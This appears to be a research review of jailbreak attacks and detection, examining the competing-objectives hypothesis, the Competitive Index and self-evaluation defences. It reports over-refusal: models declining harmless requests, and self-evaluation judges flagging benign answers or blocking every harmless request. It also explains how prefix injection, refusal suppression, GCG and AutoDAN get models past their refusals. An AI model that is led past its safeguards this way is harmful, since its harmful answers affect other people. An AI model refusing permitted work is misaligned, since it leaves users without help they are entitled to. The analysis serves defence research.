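# Measuring the conflict between helpfulness and refusal in language models under jailbreak prompts

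## Why helpfulness and refusal can conflict

Developers train a chat model, which is a large language model built for conversation, to answer questions, edit text and follow instructions. They also train it to refuse some requests, such as a request for help with a burglary. A jailbreak prompt is an input written to make the model answer a request it was trained to refuse. One common explanation of why these prompts work, the competing objectives hypothesis, is that they bring the model's training to be helpful into conflict with its training to refuse, and the helpfulness training has the stronger effect. The hypothesis was first stated in words, and researchers have since tried to measure the conflict as a number computed from the model itself and to test whether that number predicts which jailbreaks succeed.

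### How developers build a chat model

*Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) describes the stages of training for engineers outside the field. In pretraining, a neural network repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text, and the training procedure adjusts the network's numerical weights to reduce its prediction error. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably answer questions, let alone decline them. In instruction tuning, developers continue the training on instructions paired with example answers. They then use preference training, which adjusts the model based on judgements about which of two answers is better.

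The later stages of training use far less computation than the first. For GPT-3 and InstructGPT, the version of it that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, Türkoğlu cites 3,640 petaflop/s-days for pretraining, 4.9 for training on example answers and 60 for training on preferences. The two later stages, which made the model polite, obliging or cautious, used less than two per cent of the total.

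In the classic form of preference training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. Developers then fit a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a score r, so that the scores reproduce the human choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If answer A scores two points above answer B, the formula gives an 88% chance that a person prefers A. The chat model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a newer method, skips the reward model and trains directly on the preferred and rejected answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) analyses the open pipelines behind the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models. These pipelines train on example answers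 first, then use DPO, then use reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

### Where the two aims pull apart

A "better" answer can mean one that is more helpful or one that is less harmful. *Safe RLHF* (2023) illustrates the difference with two answers to a question about how to become a serial killer. The fuller and better organised answer is more helpful but also more harmful.

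Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured how far preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness diverge. Crowdworkers held ordinary conversations with a model and picked the more helpful of two answers at each turn. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful one, which the researchers treated as the worse answer in training. The researchers then trained reward models on mixtures of the two datasets, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of ten per cent, each totalling 42,000 comparisons. A reward model trained on only one kind of data did significantly worse than chance on the other, which means it had learned a preference that conflicted with the other data.

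Mixing the data fixes much of this, at least in large models. When Bai and colleagues multiplied the weight on harmlessness by ten, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a reward model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) reports larger losses in 54 reward models trained on the same family of data. Of the judgements that a helpful-only or harmless-only model got right, the mixed model also got 57% right on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. The figures were much higher for simple behaviours, such as 87% for refusing offensive requests. These models came from the small GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, so given Bai and colleagues' result on size, the averages probably overstate the conflict in a current chat model.

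The conflict also appears in finished chat models. Early in their project, Bai and colleagues had models that recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. They attribute this to the fact that a flat refusal scores very well on provocative prompts and is easy to learn, while being helpful is hard. The data made the problem worse because crowdworkers had picked the more harmful answer, so the models were never trained on what a good reply to a harmful request looks like. The researchers partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

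A refusal is a reply that declines a request, such as a model saying it cannot help when asked for burglary advice. Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) gives the example of Llama-3-8B declining to create a website because the site would feature debatable content.

The evidence is split on whether models that refuse harmful requests more often also refuse more of the harmless ones. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports a strong rank correlation of 0.836 between safety scores and over-refusal. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* finds almost no correlation (−0.032) between over-refusal and harmful compliance across 21 models. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) also finds no overall link across 72 models, but within families of already safe models, the more cautious versions tended to refuse harmless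 instructions more often.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) follows several model families through training, which is more informative than comparing different developers' products. Between the pretrained and finished versions of Apertus, a score for unsafe answers on a multilingual test fell from 12.2 to 0.7, while over-refusal on a standard benchmark rose from 2.1% to 82.6%. For Llama-3.1, the unsafe-answer score fell from 19.8 to 0.8, but over-refusal rose only from 2.1% to 4.6%. Safety training can evidently make a model much less helpful, but it does not have to. These figures do not measure what happens inside a model on a single prompt, which determines whether a jailbreak succeeds.

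### How the model picks its next token

A chat model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a logit, a raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits l into probabilities p that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ)

Suppose the vocabulary held only four tokens, "Sure", "Sorry", "Here" and "The", with logits 4, 3, 2 and 0. Their probabilities would be about 0.66, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.01.

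The software then selects a token. At a sampling temperature of zero, it always selects the most probable one, here "Sure". In top-p sampling, it first finds the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen value p₀, called the top-p set. *Alignment-Enhanced Decoding* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) credits this method to Holtzman and colleagues. If p₀ is 0.8, the set is "Sure" and "Sorry", and if p₀ is 0.95, it also includes "Here". The software draws one token from the set in proportion to the probabilities and appends it to the text. The model then computes new logits for the next step.

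In this example, with p₀ at 0.8, the model would open with "Sorry" a little over a quarter of the time, so it could refuse a prompt on one run and answer the same prompt on the next. The opening also affects the rest of the response, because each later token depends on the text so far, and few texts that begin by agreeing go on to decline.

### The hypothesis of competing objectives

The idea that jailbreaks exploit this conflict comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed two ways in which safety training fails. The first is competing objectives, where a prompt forces a choice between a forbidden answer and a reply that pretraining and instruction tuning heavily penalise. The second is mismatched generalization, where the prompt lies outside anything the safety training covered, but the model still understands it from its much broader pretraining. The paper's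 main example of this is a request in an unusual encoding. The tendency to refuse is outweighed under competing objectives but hardly triggered under mismatched generalization.

Two families of attack exploit competing objectives in a model's training. Prefix injection tells the model to begin its answer with an agreeable opening. This instruction looks harmless, and training penalises refusing harmless instructions. Once the model has written the opening, the patterns it learned in pretraining favour continuing. Refusal suppression tells the model not to use the usual wording of refusals. Following this instruction lowers the probability of the tokens that would begin a refusal, and once the model has begun to answer, it tends to continue.

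They tested these and other attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, which were leading models in spring 2023 and are now of historical interest. The main test used 32 harmful requests from the developers' own safety testing. They ran the models at temperature zero and labelled every answer by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear. The table gives the share of requests that received an on-topic answer.

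| Condition | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Prefix injection | 22% | 0% |
| The same with a neutral opening | 6% | 0% |
| Refusal suppression | 25% | 16% |
| The same with its rules reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Best combination of attacks for each model | 94% | 84% |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

On a further 317 requests, which the authors had not seen while designing the attacks, the best combinations of attacks had success rates of 93% on GPT-4 and 89% on Claude v1.3.

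The highest success rates are weak evidence for competing objectives in particular, because the most successful combinations of attacks also encode the request and so exploit mismatched generalization as well. The paired rows provide cleaner evidence, because a small change in content removes most or all of the effect. But with only 32 requests, the difference between 22% and 6% is the difference between seven requests and two. The hypothesis also doesn't explain why prefix injection never worked on Claude v1.3 while refusal suppression sometimes did. The labels record only whether the jailbreak got past the model's refusal, not whether the answers were accurate or good.

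Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would not solve the problem. They pointed out that InstructGPT's training objective contains terms that keep the model close to its pretrained state, which builds in a tradeoff between safety and pretraining. It is unclear how much those terms matter, since Bai and colleagues set a similar penalty so low in their own training that they thought it might be unnecessary. Even without such a penalty, the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in the preference data would remain.

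All of this is qualitative. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the internals of either model, so they were "limited to indirect confirmation of our hypotheses." They do not measure how strongly the objectives compete on a given prompt, or how close a failed attack came to succeeding.

Some current open models resist fixed jailbreak texts far better than others. When Neuwinger and colleagues placed harmful requests inside such texts, GPT-OSS-20B gave unsafe answers in 0.2% of cases, Qwen3.5-27B in fewer than 0.1% and Apertus-8B-Instruct in 31.8%. When the requests were harmless, GPT-OSS-20B refused 56.0% of them, Qwen3.5-27B 31.1% and Apertus-8B-Instruct 5.3%. The two more resistant models seem to give up a good deal of helpfulness for safety whenever a prompt looks like an attack. These figures may overstate the loss of helpfulness, because human experts agreed with only 65% of the study's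 "harmless" labels.

### Intent, success and prediction

Researchers testing a measure of conflict need to specify exactly what it should predict. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) distinguish harmful intent from realized success, which are easy to confuse. Harmful intent is a property of the request, so a request for burglary instructions has it even if every model refuses. Realized success occurs when a given model, under given sampling, produces an answer that a given judge calls harmful. For example, one widely shared role-play prompt got GPT-4 to answer 75% of Wei and colleagues' 32 requests but got Claude v1.3 to answer none.

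The results also depend on the judge. Neuwinger and colleagues had independent models re-label a sample of answers and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was 0.90 for over-refusal, but for attack success it was only 0.40 with one model and 0.46 with the other, mostly because the main judge also counted partial and dual-use answers as unsafe.

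Attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. Luo and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 100 requests with harmful intent, each inside a jailbreak text. The model gave harmful answers to 27 of them, a rate of 27%.

The usual measure of how well a score predicts an outcome is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two successful jailbreaks score 0.9 and 0.4, and two failed ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The successful jailbreak scores higher in three of the four possible success-failure pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value below 0.5 means the score tends to rank failures above successes.

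How useful an AUROC is depends on the choice of positives and negatives. A score can separate harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly and still be useless for predicting which harmful requests the model will answer.

### What a measure of conflict has to do

A measure of this conflict should rise when the tendencies to comply and to refuse are both active, and stay low when only one is. Uncertainty about the next token does not by itself show conflict, since a model may give similar probabilities to "Sure" and "Certainly", which both begin a compliant answer. This distinction matters for the Competitive Index of Liu and colleagues, which they build from the size of the top-p set.

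A measure of this conflict should also show whether the model is more likely to comply or refuse. If it records only how close the two probabilities are, it gives the same result when "Sure" has a probability of 0.9 and "Sorry" 0.1 as when those values are reversed, even though the model is likely to comply in the first case and refuse in the second.

A measure of conflict should also predict the outcome, scoring successful jailbreaks higher than failed ones when all the requests are harmful. The hypothesis itself limits how well it can do this. If a jailbreak works because safety training never covered that kind of input, the tendency to refuse is barely active, so an accurate measure of conflict should be low even though the attack succeeds.

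## The Competitive Index: counting plausible next tokens

Liu and colleagues tried to measure competing objectives by counting the tokens that a model might plausibly write next. A harmless question usually leaves only a few likely openings for the answer. They reason that a jailbreak prompt makes both agreeable and refusing openings likely, so the list of plausible tokens grows. Their Competitive Index compares the length of that list with the longest list the same model produces on harmless prompts.

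### Building the index

The calculation begins with the Candidate Count, S, which is the number of tokens in the top-p set for the next token. In the earlier four-token example, S is 2 when p₀ is 0.8 and 3 when p₀ is 0.95.

Typical counts vary from model to model, so Liu and colleagues put them on a common scale. They run each model on harmless prompts, compute S before the model has written anything, and keep the largest value, S_t. The harmless prompts come from three public datasets: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and Alpaca (general instructions). The index is then

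I = S / S_t

Suppose the largest count on harmless prompts is 10. A new prompt with an S of 4 has an index of 0.4, and one with an S of 25 has an index of 2.5. The threshold is 1, the index of the most open-ended harmless prompt in the sample. Liu and colleagues interpret a higher index as a sign of competition between the model's objectives and of a greater risk from jailbreaks.

Alignment-Enhanced Decoding (AED), the defence that Liu and colleagues built on the index, repeats the count at every later token, but their published counts are for the first token of the answer.

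### Why a conflict might lengthen the list

The argument for the index is that conflict increases the number of plausible next tokens. If a prompt makes the model likely to comply, the top-p set contains openings such as "Sure". If safety training still has some effect, the set also contains openings such as "Sorry", so it is larger than it would be with either group alone.

*SafeDecoding*, a paper on another defence that changes how a model selects tokens, provides some independent support for this. It reports that under attack, tokens that lead to harmful responses have higher probabilities than tokens that lead to harmless ones, but responses with safety disclaimers still appear near the top of the ranking. So an attack can make refusal less likely without removing it from the list, though this finding doesn't establish whether the list also gets longer.

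Liu and colleagues illustrate the growth with two distributions from Llama-2. The jailbreak prompt gives these most probable first tokens:

| Token | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Hello | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| Hey | 0.044 | 0.404 |
| Hi | 0.042 | 0.446 |
| How | 0.036 | 0.482 |
| What | 0.022 | 0.504 |

With p₀ at 0.5, the set needs all six tokens. For the harmless prompt, "Hello" alone has a probability of 0.89, so S is 1. Raising p₀ to 0.9 would widen the gap. The 18 tokens listed for the jailbreak prompt add up to only about 0.64, and no other token can have a probability above 0.008, so the set would need at least 50 tokens, while the harmless prompt would need two.

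The count matches the authors' prediction, but the tokens give little support to their explanation. Three of the six are greetings, and they account for about three quarters of the set's probability if "I" is excluded. "Sure" is fifteenth on the full list, with a probability of 0.009, and "Sorry" does not appear. The token "I" could begin either a refusal ("I cannot") or a helpful reply ("I would be glad to"). Most of the extra tokens seem to come from uncertainty about how to start a conversation.

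The two prompts differ in more than harmfulness. The harmless message is "Hi", which nearly determines the reply. It also comes with a system prompt, a standing instruction that a developer places before the conversation. Liu and colleagues found that system prompts lower the index, so part of the contrast may be unrelated to the jailbreak.

### How often the index rises under attack

The larger test covered five open chat models, all small and now old. It compared prompts from the three harmless datasets with prompts from two kinds of attack, GCG and AutoDAN. GCG prompts contain a stretch of unreadable text, while AutoDAN prompts are fluent prose.

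On harmless prompts the index was typically close to zero. On jailbreak prompts it was often 2 or more, and some values were 100 times the threshold. Every value above 2 is plotted as 2 to keep the plots readable. The table lists the share of values above 2 for each model and attack, beside the share of prompts that each model refused without any added defence.

| Model | GCG: high index | GCG: refused | AutoDAN: high index | AutoDAN: refused |
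|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 73.5% | 75.5% | 48% | 43.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 64.55% | 60.0% | 82.73% | 45.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 43.3% | 73.3% | 16% | 74.0% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 67% | 62.0% | 1% | 22.0% |
| Guanaco-7B | 68% | 66.0% | 37% | 40.0% |

Under the AutoDAN attack, 82.73% of Vicuna's Competitive Index values were high, compared with only 16% for Llama-3 and 1% for Gemma.

Gemma is the clearest counterexample to the idea that a high index signals danger. It refused only 22% of the AutoDAN prompts, so 78% of the attacks succeeded by the paper's measure, yet its index almost never rose. An unusually large S_t cannot fully explain this, because Gemma had high index values on 67% of GCG prompts.

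A more likely explanation is how the attacks work. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes GCG and AutoDAN as searching for prompts that make a chosen harmful output as probable as possible. If the search goes well enough, one agreeable opening takes nearly all the probability, and the top-p set shrinks to one or two tokens. The first token then no longer shows any competition, so the index is lowest when the model is most certain to comply.

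Across the ten combinations of model and attack, the correlation between the share of high indices and the attack success rate is −0.39, or 0.10 without Gemma and AutoDAN. Ten points are too few to establish a relationship in either direction, but they offer no sign that the index is higher where attacks succeed more often.

The success rates are approximate. Liu and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a fixed list, such as "illegal" or "it's important to note that". A harmful answer with a short warning would count as a refusal, so the true success rates may be higher.

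### Successful and failed attacks

The plots leave out the attacks that the models blocked, so they compare successful jailbreaks only with harmless prompts. The high values might come from something that all jailbreak prompts share, whether or not they succeed.

The published percentages suggest that high indices may also have been common among failed attacks. For Vicuna, the percentages correspond to high indices on 91 of 110 AutoDAN prompts and 71 of 110 GCG prompts, and to refusals of 50 and 66 prompts. They therefore seem to cover every attempt, unlike the plots. If both AutoDAN figures describe the same 110 prompts, at least 31 of the 50 that Vicuna refused had a high index, because 91 and 50 add up to 31 more than 110. The same arithmetic gives at least 27 of the 66 refused GCG prompts. This is an inference from rounded percentages.

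In *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025) also found that harmless prompts usually leave one or two highly probable first tokens, while attacked prompts leave more. This supports the basic observation behind the Competitive Index. But they kept only attacks that a separate safety model judged successful, so their data cannot show whether failed attacks leave fewer such tokens than successful ones.

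### The effect of a system prompt

The index also changes with the system prompt, even under the same attack. Under GCG, 75.5% of Llama-2's indices exceeded the threshold when the model had no system prompt. With a system prompt telling it to give helpful and not harmful responses, the share fell to 41.5%. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a fall in competition.

The paper's appendix gives 73.5% for Llama-2 under GCG, while the main text gives 75.5%. The two figures may use different cut-offs, since the main text refers to values above the threshold and the appendix to values above twice the threshold. The discrepancy could also be an error.

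The fall has at least two explanations. The instruction may strengthen the tendency to refuse until it clearly outweighs the tendency to comply, which would reduce the conflict. It could also make the opening more predictable on any prompt, harmful or not, because it specifies what sort of reply to give. Comparing harmless prompts with and without the instruction would help distinguish the two. Each condition would also need its own S_t, or a general narrowing of the model's openings would look like a reduction in conflict.

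In either case, an index is specific to the model, prompt and system prompt used. A value measured without a system prompt may not apply to the same model inside a product, where the developer has usually added one.

### What the count responds to

Two invented distributions show the difference between conflict and a long list. In both, p₀ is 0.9 and S_t is 10.

In the first case, a token that begins a refusal has a probability of 0.50 and one that begins a compliant answer has 0.49. Refusal and compliance are almost equally likely, but two tokens are enough to reach a cumulative probability of 0.9, so S is 2 and the index is 0.2, far below the threshold.

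In the other distribution, fifty tokens each have a probability of 0.02, and all of them begin a compliant answer. The model is certain to comply, and only the wording is uncertain. It takes 45 tokens to reach a total probability of 0.9, so the index is 4.5.

The index is therefore more than 20 times higher where there is no conflict than where the conflict is nearly even. If the model had instead given the compliant token a probability of 0.99, S would have been 1 and the index 0.1, so going from near-certainty to an even split adds one token to the count.

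A defender of the index could reply that real refusals and real answers can each begin in many ways, so a conflict would bring in more than two tokens. This is true, but there is a limit to how much it can add. Suppose that the model's distribution under conflict is a blend of two others, one for complying and one for refusing. Take the top-p set of each and merge them. The merged set contains at least p₀ of the probability in both distributions, so it contains at least p₀ of any blend of them. It follows that

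S(blend) ≤ S(comply) + S(refuse)

If neither distribution alone has more plausible next tokens than the most open-ended harmless prompt, neither count exceeds S_t, so the blend's index cannot exceed 2. Liu and colleagues report values up to 100 times the threshold. A real network may not combine the two distributions this neatly, but the limit shows that adding ordinary refusals to ordinary answers cannot explain the highest values. The model must also be much less certain within at least one of the two groups. The unreadable text in GCG prompts is an obvious candidate for the cause, since an unclear request leaves many possible ways to begin a response.

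The count also ignores which side is ahead, since nothing in the formula depends on what the tokens mean.

Measuring only the first token can hide a conflict. If "I" has a probability of 0.95, S is 1 and there appears to be no conflict, but the next token might be "cannot" or "can" with nearly equal probability. Counting at later positions would reveal this split, though it would still add only one or two tokens to the set.

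### Entropy and perplexity

There are older ways to measure how widely a distribution spreads its probability. Entropy is the average surprise of the next token:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

The entropy H is zero when one token is certain and highest when all tokens are equally likely. With natural logarithms, e raised to the power of H gives the perplexity, which is easier to interpret because it can be read as a number of choices. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes it as an average of the number of real choices for the next token. A model that gives every token the same probability has a perplexity equal to the size of its vocabulary.

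*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) extends this idea from single tokens to whole answers. The possible answers form a tree that branches at each token, and the paper defines its branching factor as the average number of plausible choices at each step. If an answer has N tokens and the effective number of possible answers is T, the branching factor B satisfies Bᴺ = T.

Perplexity improves on the Candidate Count because it uses every probability and needs no p₀. But it has the same problem with conflict, as the invented distributions in this table show. In the first two rows, a single other token has the remaining probability of 0.01.

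| Distribution | Competitive Index | Entropy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One compliant token at 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 1.06 |
| Refusal at 0.50, compliance at 0.49 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 2.10 |
| Fifty compliant tokens at 0.02 | 4.5 | 3.91 | 50 |

Entropy and perplexity respond to the even split a little more smoothly than the count does, but both are still far higher for the fifty interchangeable tokens than for the split, because they also measure spread rather than conflict.

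The choice of p₀ can also change which of two prompts looks more conflicted. Chen and colleagues give an example in which sample A has logits of 10, 9 and 1, and sample B has logits of 10, 8 and 8. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.731, 0.269 and 0.0001 for A, and 0.787, 0.106 and 0.106 for B. With p₀ at 0.75, A has two candidates and B has one. With p₀ at 0.9, A still has two but B has three, so the order reverses.

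Chen and colleagues use the example to show that temperature has a similar effect. Dividing the logits by 2 before applying the softmax lowers the highest probability to 0.619 for A and 0.576 for B, so A replaces B as the more confident sample. A measure of spread depends on settings like these as well as on the model and the prompt.

### What related measures find

The measure Chen and colleagues tested is the probability of the most likely first token. When it is low, no single token is much more likely than the rest, so the Candidate Count should generally be high. They compared harmless prompts with AutoDAN prompts and with hand-written attacks that they sorted into competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

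On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the top token was less probable under both AutoDAN and an attack that uses enciphered text. The paper classifies the enciphered attack as mismatched generalization, so the tendency to refuse should barely be active. If uncertainty rises there too, a longer list of plausible next tokens is not enough to show that competing objectives are the cause.

Vicuna showed the opposite result under AutoDAN. The AUROC for detecting jailbreaks by low confidence was 0.17 for the 7-billion-parameter version and 0.05 for the 13-billion-parameter version, which means Vicuna was usually more confident on AutoDAN prompts than on harmless ones. The AUROC was 0.89 for both sizes of Llama-2, and 0.71 and 0.77 for the two Guanaco models.

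The Vicuna result is hard to reconcile with the 82.73% of high indices that Liu and colleagues found for the same attack on the 7-billion-parameter model. The two teams used different harmless prompts, which may explain some of the difference. The measures can also disagree on a single distribution. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.85 and 300 others have 0.0005 each. The model is confident, but with p₀ at 0.9 the set contains 101 tokens. If a harmless prompt gives one token a probability of 0.50 and four others 0.10 each, the model is less confident, but the set contains only five tokens. If something like this happened with Vicuna, its high indices came from a long tail of unlikely tokens, even though the model was largely confident about how to begin.

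Results were also mixed for hand-written competing-objectives attacks. The top-token probability had an AUROC of 0.92 on the smaller Llama-2 but 0.43 on the smaller Vicuna. Chen and colleagues raised the Vicuna figure to 0.80 by adding a short supportive instruction to the prompt and adjusting the temperature. According to them, the instruction raises the model's confidence on harmless prompts but receives less attention when a jailbreak prompt is present. This explanation does not require the model's objectives to be in conflict.

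Candogan and colleagues record the probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens at each of the first five positions of the answer, then train a classifier on these 250 values. The classifier can learn patterns that a single count discards, such as one dominant token followed by a long tail. Its input still doesn't identify which tokens are refusals, and it is designed to recognise attacks regardless of why they work.

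*What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) computes the entropy of the next-token distribution at intermediate layers for each position in the prompt. The paper argues that a detector should use trends across these positions, not only a summary of the whole prompt. It targets the label "jailbreak" or "benign" and explicitly leaves out whether a prompt produces a harmful answer.

### Setting the scale by a maximum

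The index depends heavily on S_t, the count from a single harmless prompt. One unusually open-ended prompt can double S_t and so halve every index for that model. Adding more harmless prompts can raise S_t but never lower it, so a larger sample makes the index less sensitive to attacks.

Using the maximum calibration count as the threshold limits false alarms. If a new harmless prompt comes from the same source as n calibration prompts, the chance that its count exceeds all of theirs is at most 1/(n + 1). With 270 calibration prompts, this is about 0.4%. This bound is not guaranteed if new prompts come from a different source. Exam questions and mathematics problems tend to restrict how an answer can begin, while a request for a story or a name for a cat does not. A harmless creative request could therefore exceed the threshold because there are many good ways to begin an answer.

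The same choice makes the separation in the plots look more impressive than it is. Because S_t is the largest count in the calibration sample, no prompt in that sample can have an index above 1. Liu and colleagues took their calibration prompts and their harmless test prompts from the same three datasets. To the extent that the prompts overlap, the definition guarantees that no harmless values exceed the threshold.

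They also used a maximum to set the threshold for a competing defence, which rejects prompts with unusually high perplexity. Perplexity here measures how surprising the prompt's text is, not the choice of the next token in the answer. The largest value among 30 MMLU prompts was between 5.18 and 5.68 for four of the models but 70.2 for Gemma. A maximum cannot show whether Gemma's perplexity was high on most of the prompts or just one.

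Reporting a high percentile of the harmless counts would make the scale less dependent on one prompt. Another option, used by Chen and colleagues, is the AUROC, which accounts for every possible threshold. S_t then makes no difference within a single model, because dividing every count by the same number doesn't change their order.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not investigate why the index varies so much among jailbreak prompts. They also left the differences between models largely unexplored, but suggest that architecture and training data may be responsible. It is therefore unclear what the index measures, particularly since Gemma complies with most AutoDAN prompts at low index values, while the index for other prompts reaches 100 times the threshold.

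## Self-evaluation: reading a model's judgement of its own output

The Competitive Index measures how many next tokens are plausible, but not what they mean. Liu and colleagues combine it with a second signal they call self-evaluation. Other researchers use the same term for quite different calculations. In all of them, information about whether an output is safe comes from the model that wrote it or from a lightly modified copy.

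| Signal | Text the model receives | What researchers record |
|---|---|---|
| Post-alignment logits | Partial answer only | Scores for the next token |
| Explicit judgement | Finished answer and a question about harm | "Yes" or "No" |
| Hidden-state score | Prompt, partial answer and a possible next token | A classifier's score |
| Disclaimer probability | Prompt, partial answer and the start of a warning | How likely the rest of the warning is |
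| Self-scoring | Prompt and finished answer | One score for harmlessness, one for helpfulness |

The first two signals leave out the user's prompt. This removes the jailbreak text, but also information that can determine whether an answer is harmful.

### Continuing the answer without the prompt

To choose the n-th token of an answer, a model normally uses the user's prompt, x, and the tokens it has already written, y₁ to yₙ₋₁. Liu and colleagues add a second calculation that leaves out the prompt, and they call its results post-alignment logits:

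L_model = LLM(yₙ | x₁, …, x_m, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

L_post = LLM(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The second calculation can restore a refusal because it removes the instructions that suppressed the refusal. Suppose a jailbreak prompt that includes an instruction not to add warnings has led a model to write the first lines of a guide to burglary. Both the instruction and those lines affect the next token in the ordinary calculation, but only the lines affect it in the second, so a warning or a late refusal may become more likely.

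In this calculation, the model predicts the next token as usual, but from a shorter text, and nothing measures whether that text is harmful. If the partial answer opens with enthusiastic agreement, that opening still makes similar text more likely after the prompt is removed.

At the first token, the signal contains no information about the request. Liu and colleagues put the label "Assistant:" before the partial answer so that the input is never empty. Before the model has written anything, this label is the whole input, so the post-alignment logits are the same for a request for a cake recipe and a request for burglary advice. They reflect only how the model tends to open a reply when it has no question to answer. Any safety benefit at this step therefore has to come from weakening the influence of the prompt.

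At later tokens, the difficulty is that the model does not have the user's question. It cannot tell whether "The house is usually empty between" is part of a reply to a holidaymaker or to a burglar. After "The capital is", it cannot tell which country the user asked about, so a defence that always relied on these logits would also damage harmless answers.

In their mathematical argument for the defence, Liu and colleagues assume that removing the prompt raises the logit of a safe token and lowers that of a harmful one. Their main experiments test the whole defence, which combines the logits computed with and without the prompt. Testing the assumption separately would require comparing the two sets of logits on partial answers that people had labelled as harmful or harmless.

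### Asking the model whether its answer is harmful

A more direct approach is to ask the model to judge its own output. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) did this earlier for factual accuracy in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They had models of up to 52 billion parameters answer questions in areas such as trivia, arithmetic and programming. They then showed each model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and recorded the probability of "True". When the largest models gave "True" a probability above 50%, the answer was far more likely to be correct than their answers overall.

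The method depended heavily on how the researchers wrote the prompt. Without worked examples, the probabilities were poorly calibrated (they did not match how often the answers were correct) and typically close to 50%. In a related multiple-choice test, replacing one option with "none of the above" sharply reduced accuracy. The models are old, and the researchers asked them to judge truth, which is easier to check than harm.

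Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Self Defense*, applied the same idea to jailbreaks. A second instance of a model receives the finished answer, without the user's prompt, and classifies it as harmful or harmless. They tested GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, using 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from each. They also varied whether the question about harm came before or after the answer. The false alarms in the table are harmless answers that the second instance classified as harmful.

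| Judge | Source of answers | Accuracy, question first | Accuracy, question last | False alarms, question first | False alarms, question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 98% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 77% | 94.6% | 42% | 9% |
| Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 81.8% | 80% | 38% |

Both judges identified at least 96% of the harmful answers in every condition. Nearly all of Llama 2's errors were false alarms, and moving the question to the end removed more than half of them. When the question came first, Llama 2 flagged instructions for opening a spreadsheet as harmful.

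Phute and colleagues conclude that the method reduces attack success to "virtually 0", but 50 harmful answers are too few to support that conclusion. When each judge caught 49 of its own 50, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate was about 89% to almost 100%. The harmful answers were also easy cases, at least for Llama 2, because the researchers hand-picked explicitly harmful ones. They tried to include an automated GCG-style attack but could not get it to work.

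*Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (2024) criticises the limited testing of attacked inputs and reports that models can identify attacked inputs and outputs with high accuracy. Its self-evaluation method still worked on text with an added attack string, while Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, failed. The paper also notes that the evaluator itself can be attacked.

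Results were less uniform in later tests on other models. In *Root Defense Strategies*, Zeng, Shang and colleagues (2025) compared their own defence with Phute and colleagues' method. Averaged over three sets of harmful requests, the latter cut Vicuna-7B's compliance from 42.3% to 7.7%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 2% to 13%. For Llama-3, compliance fell from 2% to zero and refusals of harmless requests rose from 6% to 29%.

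With self-evaluation as a defence, Llama 2 blocked every harmless request, compared with 32.5% without it, and its helpfulness on general instructions fell from 4.59 to 1.35 on a five-point scale. Phute and colleagues had found a false-alarm rate of 9% for the same model family judging its own answers. Differences in wording or in the test requests might explain the gap, but such a large variation makes it hard to treat the judgement as a stable property of the model.

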